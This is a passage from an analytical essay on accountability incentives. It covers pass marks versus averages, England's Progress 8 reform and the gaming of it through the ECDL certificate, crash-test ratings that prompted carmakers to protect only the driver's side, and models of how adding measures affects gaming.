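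More cut-offs also mean more borderline cases. With the same even spread and noise of 10, a single cut-off at 50 puts about 8 percent of pupils on the wrong side, while cut-offs at 30, 50 and 70 put about 24 percent in the wrong band. The average error in credit is the same, because there are three times as many mistakes but each is a third as large. Misclassification is therefore a weak objection to levels that only feed into a total, but a strong one when the level itself has consequences for a pupil or school.

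These two uses of levels conflict. Setting lines two standard deviations apart spreads help almost evenly, but it puts roughly two pupils in five in the wrong band. A designer can award credit in fine steps and report results in a few broad bands, although the evidence from showroom labels suggests that people will aim for the broad bands too.

The position of each cutoff also matters. A cutoff in a crowded part of the score distribution misclassifies more people than one in a sparse part, but a cutoff does not motivate anyone if no one scores near it. The Chicago results support setting at least one cutoff low on the scale.

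Broad bands can make people work harder than exact scores do. *Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who care mainly about their rank in the class. For example, a strong student might score between 80 and 100 if she works and between 70 and 80 if she doesn't, while a weak student might score between 50 and 60 if he works and less than 50 if he doesn't. With exact scores she always beats him, so neither has a reason to work.

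If an A instead starts at 90 and a B at 50, both students gain from working. When both work, the strong student gets an A half the time and otherwise ties with the weaker one on a B. If she stops working, she always ties with him, and if he stops, he always gets a C and loses. The example works only if the A is hard enough that the strong student sometimes misses it. Dubey and Geanakoplos likewise found that the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are strong students. The argument is weaker where people care about their own result or about money, and it applies to effort of any kind, including effort to game the test.

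Another argument for broad grades applies where taking part is voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, point out that a certifier who publishes exact scores may deter firms of middling quality from applying. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and certification costs a firm 40. With exact scores, only firms above 80 apply, and buyers can't tell the other four-fifths apart. With a simple pass at 50, every firm above 50 applies, because buyers value a pass at 75 and an uncertified firm at 25. Buyers then know less about the best firms but more about the market as a whole, and their average squared error falls from 427 to 208. If certification cost 20 instead, exact scores would inform buyers better than a pass mark of 50, though Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that some coarse scheme would do better still. This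 argument doesn't apply to schools or banks that have to take part.

### From a points index to an average

A points index turns levels into a single number. The education researcher Morgan Polikoff (2017), in *Beyond Proficiency*, describes a pass rate as a crude index that gives 1 point for each proficient pupil and 0 for everyone else. He suggests giving 0 for a pupil far below basic, 0.3 for below basic, 0.7 for basic, 1 for proficient and 1.1 for advanced, then averaging the points across the school. Moving a pupil from basic to proficient then adds 0.3 points instead of 1, and moving one from below basic to basic adds 0.4 instead of 0. Moving a pupil from proficient to advanced adds only 0.1, so a school still has little reason to stretch its best pupils.

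In an Education Week article, Polikoff compares two imaginary California schools, each with 40 percent of pupils proficient or better. The index gives 25 points for below basic, 50 for basic, 75 for proficient and 100 for advanced.

| | Below basic | Basic | Proficient | Advanced | Pass rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60 |
| School B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 50 |

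(The article prints 65 for School A, but its weights give 60.) Under a pass rate, both schools would get the same help or sanction, although School B has twice as many pupils in the lower band.

The choice of weights is a judgment about whose progress matters most. Polikoff had wanted the US Department of Education to let states use simple averages. The rules the department issued at the end of the Obama administration allowed only indices in which an advanced pupil's extra credit could not fully make up for a pupil below proficient. Polikoff's own weights meet this condition, since one advanced and one basic pupil average 0.9 while two proficient pupils average 1. He noted that states could still get very close to an average by using 10, 20 or 100 categories.

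With an average, a point gained by a pupil at 20 counts as much as a point gained by a pupil at 50 or 80, however precise the test is. A school will then focus on the pupils who can gain a point with the least effort. If the weakest pupils need the most teaching for each point, they may still lose out, even though their distance from a pass mark no longer matters. A designer who wants to protect them has to give their gains extra weight. In 2016, England replaced the pass mark for secondary schools with an average growth measure called Progress 8.

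### Targets that start from the pupil

Polikoff argues that pass rates mostly reflect who attends a school, and averages share this weakness. A growth measure compares pupils' scores with their earlier scores, so a school whose pupils start behind can still do well. But growth measures are noisier. If two tests each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14. A growth measure can also have its own pass mark, which creates an incentive to focus help on the pupils or schools near it.

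North Carolina had such a system before No Child Left Behind. The state paid teachers and the principal a bonus if their school reached a growth target, which rose with pupils' earlier scores. In 2003, when the federal law gave schools a new reason to raise scores, the share of schools that missed the state's growth targets fell from 25 percent to 4 percent. In 2004 it rose to over 30 percent. Macartney and colleagues explain that fourth graders' high scores in 2003 had raised the targets for the same children in fifth grade. A school that anticipates this has a reason to limit its improvement, because higher scores this year make next year's bonus harder to earn.

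The same researchers used the hump they had measured to simulate other schemes. In the 2015 draft, North Carolina's growth target raised average scores by 75 percent more than its fixed target did, but left scores about 20 percent more spread out. The later version, *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2021), finds that a single fixed target creates a steep trade-off between raising performance and reducing inequality. Setting a separate target for each pupil reduced inequality in test scores by 90 percent at the same cost. A pupil with little chance of reaching a common pass mark can have a target within reach, which gives her teacher a reason to help her.

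The 90 percent figure was simulated rather than observed in schools. The simulation projects teachers' responses to one law onto a scheme with very different targets. It also counts gains on the official test as real improvement, so any score inflation in the original response carries over into the simulated results.

### Contests without a cut-off

Percentile contests do away with fixed targets. Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose paying teachers according to how their pupils rank against pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level. A pupil who starts at 20, for example, competes with others who started at 20. The teacher earns more for each of these rivals that the pupil outscores at the end of the year.

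This spreads effort because extra help is equally useful at any starting score when pupils are evenly matched. By the density calculation, if each pupil has noise of 10, one extra point of help raises the chance of winning by about 0.028, whether both started at 20, 50 or 80. Barlevy and Neal show that under certain conditions the scheme leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society. Those conditions matter because when pupils are badly matched, extra help barely changes the chance of winning, much as it barely changes the chance of passing when a pass mark is out of reach.

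Ranks also make coaching harder. To compare this year's scores with last year's, an education authority has to equate the two tests (put them on a common scale), which often means repeating some questions. According to an early version of *Pay for Percentile*, limiting the shared questions makes coaching harder but also makes the tests harder to equate properly. Equating is also difficult to check, so it is open to corruption. A contest depends only on who did better on the day, so the authority can set an entirely new test each time.

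But ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving. If every pupil learns twice as much, the average percentile stays at 50. Barlevy and Neal would use a separate test with no stakes to track the overall trend. Teachers also can't know in advance what score will be good enough, and matching pupils takes detailed records. Teachers whose pupils compete with each other have a reason not to share good ideas, so it may be better to match pupils from distant schools. A contest also doesn't help decide whether an individual pupil knows enough to graduate, and a teacher can still win it by changing answer sheets.

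In a randomized trial, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to performance pay based on pupils' percentile ranks, the class average at the end of the year, or the average gain over the year. Percentile pay worked best and produced gains across the whole range of pupils in a class. *Pay by Design*, a summary of the trial, reports that teachers also taught more intensively. This is better evidence than any simulation, and it suggests that having no cut-off does not make an average the best design. But the trial compared these three schemes with each other, and none used a pass mark, so it doesn't show how much triage any of them would remove.

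## England's change from a pass mark to an average

England is the closest available test of replacing a pass mark with an average, because the government made the change in every state secondary school at once. Until 2016, it judged these schools mainly by the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C, including English and maths. GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at 16, were then graded from A* down to G. The new headline measure, Progress 8, averages every pupil's progress across eight subject slots.

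### How schools reached five C's

*School accountability and fairness* (Burgess and Thomson, 2020) traces gaming of the old target back to 2000, when any five subjects counted. A school in Shropshire reported that all its pupils had reached the target, helped by a vocational qualification that counted as four good GCSEs. After the government required English and maths to be among the five, schools began entering pupils for those exams repeatedly, up to 12 times in extreme cases. The share of pupils taking 12 or more GCSEs or equivalents rose from 17 percent in 2006 to 48 percent in 2012.

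In the last years of the old target, a school where fewer than 40 percent of pupils met it risked an official warning or a forced transfer to an outside sponsor.

In the 2014 results, the government stopped counting any qualification as more than one GCSE, counted at most two non-GCSE qualifications per pupil, and began counting a pupil's first attempt at an exam instead of the best one. These rules closed several loopholes two years before the government dropped the pass mark, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of dropping it.

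### Progress 8 for one pupil

Progress 8 has one slot for English, one for maths, three for other academic subjects (sciences, humanities and languages) and three "open" slots for any other approved qualification. Maths counts double, and so does English if the pupil takes both language and literature, so the total is effectively a sum of ten grades. In 2016 an A* earned 8 points, an A 7, and so on down to 1 for a G. The government compares each pupil's total with the national average for pupils who had similar results at the end of primary school, and divides the difference by ten. A school's score is the average for its pupils.

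Suppose a pupil gets a C in English, a D in maths, Cs in two sciences, a D in history, a B in art, a C in drama and a D in religious studies. English gives her 10 points, maths 8, the three academic slots 14 and the open slots 15, for a total of 47. If similar pupils average 49, her score is −0.2, or a fifth of a grade per slot below theirs. She has five grades at C or above but misses the old target because of her D in maths.

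| Change to her results | Old target | Progress 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | −0.2 |
| Maths rises from D to C | Met | 0.0 |
| Maths falls from D to E | Missed | −0.4 |
| Art rises from B to A | Missed | −0.1 |
| A computing certificate worth an A replaces religious studies | Missed | +0.1 |

Under the old target, her school gained only from the C in maths, and lost nothing if she slipped to an E. Under Progress 8 every grade counts, and a one-grade improvement in maths is worth the same to the school whether a pupil moves from F to E or from B to A. But the last change in the table adds the most to the school's score, and it involves no better teaching in any subject.

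When England moved to an average, it also made other changes. Progress 8 adjusts for pupils' earlier results, which the old target ignored, and restricts what can fill five of its eight slots, whereas the old target prescribed only two subjects. Any effect is therefore the combined effect of these changes and the move to an average. Burgess and Thomson expected the adjustment to affect mainly which pupils schools wanted to admit, and the average to affect mainly how schools taught the pupils they had.

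### Did help move away from the borderline?

Burgess and Thomson first had to identify the borderline pupils, since schools published no list of them. They used primary school test results, sex and month of birth to estimate each pupil's chance of reaching the old target, and called a pupil borderline if that chance was between 40 and 60 percent. Schools probably used similar estimates, because the Fischer Family Trust, an education organization, was supplying such predictions to about 80 percent of secondary schools at the time.

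The researchers had records on 3.1 million pupils in 3,165 schools. They compared results from 2012 to 2015, before Progress 8, with results from 2016 and 2017. Their difference-in-differences design measured how much each group's results changed, then subtracted one group's change from another's. If weaker pupils' results rose by 0.02 standard deviations while borderline pupils' results fell by 0.04, the weaker pupils' relative gain would be 0.06. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' results equally, such as an easier exam. The researchers also adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and for anything that affected a whole school in a particular year.

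In English and maths, pupils below the borderline gained 0.06 standard deviations relative to borderline pupils, and those above it gained 0.01. An updated version of the study, summarized by FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyzes English school data, puts the gain below the borderline at 0.07. This is about an eighth of a grade in each subject, equivalent to one in eight of these pupils getting a grade higher in both. The updated version defines the borderline by the chance of a C in English and maths alone, and finds that the effect grew in each of the first three years.

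The gains were relative, so part of them may reflect borderline pupils doing worse. England's exam regulator also tries to keep grades steady from year to year by expecting a cohort with the same earlier results to get about the same spread of grades. National exam results therefore can't show whether pupils as a whole learned more after the change.

Disadvantaged pupils gained slightly, by about 0.01 standard deviations, mostly because 45 percent of them were below the borderline, compared with 24 percent of other pupils.

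The researchers also surveyed schools in autumn 2019 and received replies from 417, mostly from senior staff. Of the respondents, 298 had been at the same school before Progress 8 and could describe what had changed. Most said their school now ran more extra sessions for pupils who were falling behind, and most said it did not run more for pupils on the old C/D borderline. However, they reported little change in which classes had the most experienced teacher. Middle-ranked classes were slightly more likely to have that teacher both before and after the reform.

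The survey is weaker evidence than the exam results. Only 14.5 percent of eligible schools replied, response rates were low among the lowest-attaining schools, and respondents had to remember what their school was doing four or five years earlier. There was only suggestive evidence that the effect on exam results was larger in schools that reported more sessions for pupils falling behind.

### "Supportive" but not "clinching"

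Burgess and Thomson say their results support the idea that schools shifted their attention, but are not conclusive. The main difficulty is that weaker pupils were already gaining on borderline pupils by 2015, before Progress 8 took effect. Schools may have started to adjust early, since the government announced the change more than two years ahead, in October 2013. Pupils also spend several years preparing for GCSEs, so a change in teaching should affect results gradually. But an unrelated trend that began at about the same time would produce the same pattern, and every school changed at once, so no schools remained under the old target for comparison.

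The researchers tested this by allowing each group its own steady trend. The gain below the borderline fell from 0.057 to 0.016, and the gain above it rose from 0.010 to 0.020. This test may be too severe, because it treats any early response by schools as part of the trend. Still, most of the headline effect depends on what would have happened to weaker pupils without the reform, which nobody can observe.

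Nearly all the gain was among pupils below the pass mark, which is another reason for caution. If schools had been neglecting pupils on both sides of the borderline, both groups should have gained when the pass mark was removed. Schools may have put the help where they saw the greatest need, but weaker pupils had also been catching up in English and maths for years before the reform.

Other checks support the researchers' explanation. The effects were largest in schools where 35 to 45 percent of pupils had reached the old target the year before. These schools were close to the 40 percent minimum and had the strongest reason to concentrate on borderline pupils. Widening the definition of borderline to a 30 to 70 percent chance, or narrowing it to 45 to 55 percent, barely changed the result. London was an exception. Pupils above the borderline gained much more there than elsewhere, and the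 researchers couldn't explain why.

The study also has no audit measure. English and maths GCSEs mattered to schools under both systems, so some of the gain could come from coaching for those exams. Measured by average grade across all GCSEs, which attracted less attention, weaker pupils gained 0.03 and stronger pupils gained nothing. Compared with the Chicago studies of triage, the English evidence covers far more pupils and an actual change of design, but its comparison is less well controlled.

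### A computing certificate worth an A

The European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using common computer applications, could fill one of the open slots. It took few teaching hours but counted as much as a full GCSE. According to FFT Education Datalab, it was also generously scored. A distinction earned 7 points, the same as an A, but pupils who got one averaged only 4.6 in their GCSEs, between a D and a C. The pupil in the example has a GCSE average of about 4.8, so a distinction would be realistic for her.

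Almost one pupil in five took the certificate in 2016. In 2017, FFT Education Datalab counted 150,000 entries, more than a quarter of the number of pupils taking GCSEs. Some schools entered nearly everyone. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'* (2018), a blog post from the English schools inspectorate, cites an analysis that found 209 schools with more than 95 percent of pupils entered. Their average scores were:

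| English | Maths | Academic slots | Open slots | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.88 | +0.23 |

The open slots make up three-tenths of the total, so they contributed 0.26 to the overall score. Without them these schools would have looked slightly below average. Some of the 0.88 may have come from very good art or music teaching at some of the schools, but Ofsted doubted that the same children could do so much better in one group of subjects than in the rest.

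The average probably made this kind of gaming more attractive to schools for some pupils. Under the old target, an easy qualification helped the school only if a pupil was short of five passes. Under Progress 8, it could raise the score of any pupil whose weakest subject in the open group earned fewer points, including pupils who would have passed everything anyway. Schools therefore had little reason to limit this gaming to borderline pupils.

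Schools that did not enter pupils for the ECDL certificate lost a little, because Progress 8 compares pupils with a national average that ECDL results had pushed up. When Datalab recalculated the 2016 scores with ECDL points in line with pupils' GCSE results, 123 schools' scores changed by more than 0.15, while the scores of schools with few or no entries tended to rise slightly. The small loss gave other schools a reason to enter pupils for the ECDL too.

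In March 2017 the government announced that the certificate would not count from 2018. In the 2018 results, scores fell by 0.13 on average at academy trusts (groups of schools under one management) that had entered more than 80 percent of their pupils, but did not fall at trusts that had entered 40 percent or fewer. Scores at three trusts fell by about 0.4 or more, though Datalab thought the certificate might explain only half of this.

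### Which subjects pupils took

Most changes in subject choice were less blatant. Burgess and Thomson counted how many of the ten slots pupils were filling, with English and maths each counting as two. Between 2015 and 2017, the number rose by about one slot among pupils below the borderline and by half a slot among borderline pupils. It hardly changed among stronger pupils, most of whom were already filling all ten.

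Pupils mostly swapped subjects rather than taking more of them. Entries rose for GCSE science, humanities and English literature and fell for applied science, computing skills, physical education and courses in "preparation for life and work". Some of these trends had begun before Progress 8. Language entries kept falling even though languages could fill the academic slots.

It is hard to tell whether this was gaming. The government wanted more pupils to take academic subjects, and a weak pupil may be better off studying history than taking a life-skills course. But the school gains from filling the slot even if she isn't. Burgess and Thomson cite research suggesting that one of the declining life-skills certificates had helped pupils in other subjects. In their survey, 31 percent of respondents who had been at the same school for five years said pupils now took fewer optional subjects, although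 changes to GCSEs and school budgets may also have contributed.

### Pupils who left before the exams

Off-rolling means removing a pupil from a school's register for the school's benefit, which also removes the pupil from its results. Progress 8 gives schools a new reason to do this with pupils whose results might collapse. If the pupil in the example took no exams, her score under the original formula would be −4.9. In a year group of 150, this would lower the school's score by 0.033, and 25 other pupils would each have to gain a grade in maths to offset it. Under the old target, she would have counted as one failure, which one extra borderline pass would have offset.

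Burgess and Thomson followed pupils from Year 8, at age 12 or 13, to see who was still in a mainstream state school at the end of Year 11. The share who had left was already rising before Progress 8, rose faster afterwards, and was highest among weaker pupils. But in the same period, new colleges opened that admitted pupils at 14, school funding per pupil fell, and the government reformed support for special educational needs. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers found that weaker pupils became slightly more likely to stay relative to borderline pupils.

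The figures therefore don't show that Progress 8 caused more off-rolling, because they don't separate pupils whose families moved away from pupils whose schools pushed them out. Departures don't explain the main exam result, though. When Burgess and Thomson repeated the analysis with pupils who had been in a mainstream school in Year 8, wherever they finished, the gain below the borderline was still 0.057.

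The government still considers off-rolling a problem. Chantler-Hicks and Dyson, in *Schools white paper*, report plans for an internal dashboard that would flag schools with unusual pupil movements for officials to investigate.

### Why a C still mattered

The government changed how it judged schools, but colleges and employers still asked pupils for a C in English and maths, or a 4 on the new 9-to-1 scale. The government also continued to publish the share of pupils with a C in both subjects. It had planned to use that share as a second minimum standard for schools, but dropped the plan because schools would have kept targeting borderline pupils.

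Students who don't get a 4 in English or maths also have to keep studying that subject. Camden reports in *Ministers to get softer on English and maths resit entries* that about 40 percent of students start post-16 education without a 4 in one or both.

A head teacher who stopped focusing on pupils at the C/D borderline after 2016 might have raised the school's Progress 8 score while harming pupils who needed one more grade to get into college. Burgess and Thomson suggest that this conflict may partly explain why the effect was so modest. The conflict also makes the remaining focus on borderline pupils harder to criticize, since moving from a D to a C gave a pupil more opportunities than moving from an F to an E.

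In November 2026 the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that a grade 3 would no longer count as a fail. But sixth forms, colleges and employers widely treat a 4 as the lowest pass, and her statement doesn't change their entry requirements (LBC, *Compulsory spelling and grammar tests to be scrapped in primary school shake-up*).

### Progress 8 in December 2026

In 2019 ministers abolished the minimum standards attached to Progress 8, but kept the measure itself. Its subject slots are now under review. Booth reported in October that ministers had put off a decision promised for the summer (*Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices*, 2026). On 30 November the government opened a consultation on Progress 8 and a new national curriculum (Department for Education, *Education for all*, 2026). The consultation runs until February 2027.

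The stated aim is to give pupils more freedom to take creative, technical and vocational subjects while keeping an academic core. *England drops mandatory languages, adds AI GCSEs*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes a rule under which pupils would have to draw on two of four groups, which are creative subjects, technical or vocational courses, languages, and combined humanities and social sciences. This was still a proposal in early December, although the article presents it as settled. *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says* (Kenney, 2026) reports fears that humanities could take a "significant hit" and a promise from the schools minister, Georgia Gould, to monitor the effects.

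Separate proposals would bring back some cut-offs. Schools Week's *DfE set to ditch 'average' labels for school progress scores* describes a plan to sort schools into bands by rank, perhaps fifths, and to publish the share of pupils with at least a 7 in English and maths. Schools just below a band would have a reason to aim for it, and pupils on a 6 could become a new borderline group. The government is also considering an extra progress measure for pupils who start secondary school behind, based on each pupil's best combination of subjects.

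England's experience suggests that averaging reduced triage modestly, and that choosing different subjects remained an easier way to raise a school's score. A wider choice of subjects would suit pupils whom the academic slots served badly, but it would also give schools more chances to find another easy qualification like the ECDL, unless a given grade is about equally hard to earn in every subject that counts.

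## Choosing measures that cannot all be gamed the same way

Progress 8 combined results from eight subject slots, but schools could still raise their scores with one easy computing certificate. A designer therefore has to think about which measures to add as well as how many. A new measure is probably worth having only if it brings neglected work into the assessment or makes gaming harder.

### Work that nobody measures

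Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. The more attention she gives one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills tested. Both could be right, because rewarding one task can increase total effort while drawing effort away from the others.

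Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home builder who is willing to work 40 hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. With a fixed fee, she can ask for 20 hours of each and he will agree. If she adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care costs him money, so he puts all his time into speed. They prove that the best contract here has no bonus.

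The proof assumes that the builder will do some careful work without extra pay, and that speed and care compete for the same hours. If teaching basic skills made advanced ones easier to teach, the case for rewarding basic skills would be stronger. The more general result is that the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the incentive should be on the part that is easy to measure.

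A customer who can check the quality of the work as well as its speed can pay for both, so she can safely offer a bonus for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why completion bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but rare in home remodeling. They acknowledge that the bonuses may also be rare in remodeling because homeowners often change the design partway through.

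If nobody can measure the neglected work, an employer can weaken the incentive or divide the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for results, while another teaches essay writing for a fixed salary. Dividing the job doesn't work when its parts are inseparable, as speed and care are for a builder.

### The passenger's side of the car

American crash tests are a real example of neglected work and a new measure aimed at it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. From 1995 it crashed them into a barrier that overlapped 40 percent of the front, and eventually nearly every model was rated good. But drivers of good-rated vehicles were still dying in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the fatal or serious ones involved only a front corner.

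In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the vehicle's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact misses most of the main front structure, much as it does when the corner of a car hits a tree. At first only about 10 percent of vehicles were rated good and 40 percent were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

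The institute tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no front passenger. Carmakers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. However, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Kelsey Mays quoted an IIHS spokesman who said that some carmakers had reinforced only the driver's side.

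Engineers then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that one earned the equivalent of a good rating, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. The worst was the 2015 Toyota RAV4, where the maximum intrusion into the cabin was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side and the door came open. The Nissan Rogue had 10 inches more intrusion. Both vehicles had visibly different structures on each side. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but they also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side.

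Seven vehicles are a small sample, and IIHS thought normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in two of them. But another result supports the view that carmakers were responding to the small overlap test. The passenger's side of the RAV4 did well when IIHS crashed it in its older 40 percent test. Countries where people drive on the left run that older test on the other side, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has a reason to protect both sides. That reason didn't apply to the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran.

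The institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, so this was not cheating. The driver-side gains were also real. A later IIHS study of real crashes found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Buyers could learn something about the driver's protection from the rating, but they could not rely on it for the passenger's.

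In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. In the first group of 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). In April 2018 the trade publication FenderBender reported good ratings for five of seven small SUVs, though these are a different class of vehicle from the first group. By 2023 almost every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

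The new rating probably caused much of this improvement, but without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much. Carmakers may also have been preparing for another crash test the federal government was considering, and some would have strengthened both sides anyway when they next redesigned a model.

The back seat had a similar problem. The original 40 percent test used a dummy only in the driver's seat, and every vehicle eventually earned a good rating. When the institute added measurements for a rear passenger, most vehicles did not adequately protect that passenger's head and neck (IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*).

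### Separate tricks and shared tricks

Carmakers neglected a side of the car that nobody tested. When people game the existing measures instead of neglecting what isn't measured, the benefit of adding another measure depends on whether gaming it requires a new trick.

Suppose a school's score is the average of *n* equally weighted measures. Real effort raises every measure by *e* points. Each measure also has its own trick, which adds *g* points to that measure only. The school earns *b* for each point of its score, and each trick costs (*c*/2)*g*², as before.

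One more point from a trick raises the average by only 1/*n*, so it earns *b*/*n*. The school stops when the next point would cost more than that, at *cg* = *b*/*n*. Every trick is then the same size, and so is the inflation of the average:

*g* = *b*/(*nc*)

Real effort raises all the measures together, so each point of effort still earns the full *b*, however many measures there are. The table sets *b* and *c* to 1 and gives real effort the same squared cost.

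| Measures | Real gain | Inflation with separate tricks | False share of the total gain | Inflation with one shared trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 1 |

Adding measures has an advantage here over softening the consequences. Halving the reward would halve the inflation, but it would also halve the real gain, so half of the reported improvement would still be false.

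A shared trick, such as keeping the weakest pupils at home, still earns the full *b* per point, so inflation in the last column stays at 1. If a school can use both separate tricks and a shared one that is equally hard to use, total inflation with four measures is 1.25, and four-fifths of it comes from the shared trick. Blocking that trick would reduce inflation far more than adding a fifth measure.

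The calculation assumes that the reward rises steadily with the average, that using one trick does not make another easier, and that every measure captures all of the school's real effort. The last assumption is often false. If one measure covers mathematics and another covers history, the school has to work on each subject separately, and the real gain in the average also falls as 1/*n*. The false share then stays at 50 percent. The second measure still gives the school a reason to teach history, but it doesn't make the score more trustworthy.

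Because the cost is squared, the first small amount of gaming has almost no cost, so adding measures makes schools use each trick less but never drop it. A set-up cost would change this. The largest net gain from each trick is 0.5 with one measure, 0.125 with two and 0.03 with four. If each trick had a set-up cost of 0.1, perhaps because of the risk of getting caught, a school facing four measures wouldn't use any tricks.

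Adding a second measure can increase inflation if the new measure is very easy to game. Suppose the trick on the original measure still has an effort constant of 1, but the trick on the new one has a constant of 0.1. The school inflates the original measure by 0.5 and the new one by 5, so the average rises by 2.75, compared with 1 before the change. With equal weights, a second measure adds to inflation whenever its effort constant is less than a third of the original's.

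England's computing certificate gave schools an easy gain of this kind, although the maximum grade limited how much they could gain from each pupil. Giving the weaker measure less weight helps. In the example, its best weight is one-eleventh, which reduces inflation to 0.91. This is barely better than leaving the measure out, so it is worth including only if it covers something important that the other one misses.

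### What to look for in a new measure

A designer choosing a new measure can start by asking what people would neglect if they cared only about the current score. For carmakers before 2017, that was the passenger's side. Sometimes the designer can change the existing test instead of adding a separate one. The National Research Council recommends covering more of the subject and varying the form of the questions, since some questions are near copies of earlier ones and easy to coach.

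The new measure should also fail in a different way from the old one. Harris and Liu (2018), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, explain that the US government held high schools accountable for graduation rates to discourage them from pushing out pupils with low test scores. When a weak pupil leaves, the school's average test score rises but its graduation rate falls. Schools can still manipulate graduation rates, for instance by making courses easier to pass, but easier courses won't help pupils on an outside test.

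Measures are harder to game in the same way when their data come from separate sources. A teacher who marks both the coursework and the final test can inflate both. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, data on college entry came from the colleges through a national clearinghouse, so a high school could not alter the records. Gill, Lerner and Meosky warn in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* that learning objectives written by teachers for their own pupils are prone to inflation because the teachers grade themselves. American nursing homes likewise report some of the data behind their own ratings.

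Gill and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of accountability, such as test results, rules and observation by other professionals. At one New York charter school, teachers watched each other's lessons at least twice a week and gave written feedback. A colleague watching a lesson might notice that the class was memorizing test answers, which a second set of test scores might not reveal. But observation can also fail, because colleagues may be reluctant to criticize each other.

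Adding a new measure to an average reduces noise only if the new measure is reasonably reliable. If two measures each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in their average is about 7. If the second measure's noise is 30 instead, the noise in the average is about 16, which is more than the first measure has alone.

Fairer measures can also be noisier. Harris and Liu estimated that the reliability of Louisiana high schools' results fell from between 0.86 and 0.93 to between 0.76 and 0.81 after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. A reliability of 1 would mean no random variation.

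Testing takes time as well as money. Harris and Liu cite an estimate that pupils and teachers spend 20 to 25 hours a year on state standardized tests. Only the additional time and money should count against a new measure. Attendance adds little of either, because schools recorded it long before anyone used it to rate them.

### When two measures agree

A high correlation between two measures doesn't show that both are accurate, though people often treat it as a sign that they are. If some schools exclude weak pupils from two tests and others don't, the schools that exclude them will do better on both, and the results will correlate highly even if neither is a good guide to teaching. Scores on different AI benchmarks may likewise correlate partly for reasons other than ability.

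An audit measure can help separate quality from a shared trick. In the example below, the variation in each official measure has three independent parts: real quality, a trick that affects both official measures, and noise. The audit measure reflects the same quality and has the same amount of noise, but is not affected by the trick.

| Variance from quality | Variance from the shared trick | Variance from noise | Correlation between official measures | Correlation with the audit |
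|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The official measures agree equally well in both cases. Only the audit exposes the problem, as long as the trick doesn't raise the audit result too.

If every school uses the trick to the same extent, it adds the same amount to all their scores and doesn't affect any correlation, so an evaluator also needs to compare how much the average has risen on each measure. The National Research Council reports that between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics on its high-stakes state test were about four times its gains on a national assessment without such stakes. In fourth-grade reading, there were large gains on the state test but no matching gains on the national one.

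Kentucky had based its test partly on the national assessment's framework, so a difference in syllabus is a less likely explanation than usual. The state's teachers also had doubts about the gains. Over half of those surveyed said familiarity with the test had contributed a great deal to their school's gains, but only 16 percent said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

School measures can also agree because of who attends the school. In Louisiana, high schools with more poor pupils had lower test scores, graduation rates and college entry rates. After Harris and Liu adjusted for pupils' characteristics in eighth grade, poverty no longer correlated with the graduation and college measures but still correlated with the test measure. Two measures that mostly reflect family background can agree closely yet provide little information about the school.

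### School measures that predict adult life

Harris and Liu argue that school ratings should give more weight to results that predict how pupils do as adults, provided schools have some control over those results. Because earlier research they cite links years of education to adult outcomes, even among people with similar test scores, they favor college entry, which they call the strongest predictor. They also cite clear evidence that finishing high school improves later life, while the research linking attendance to adult outcomes is partly correlational.

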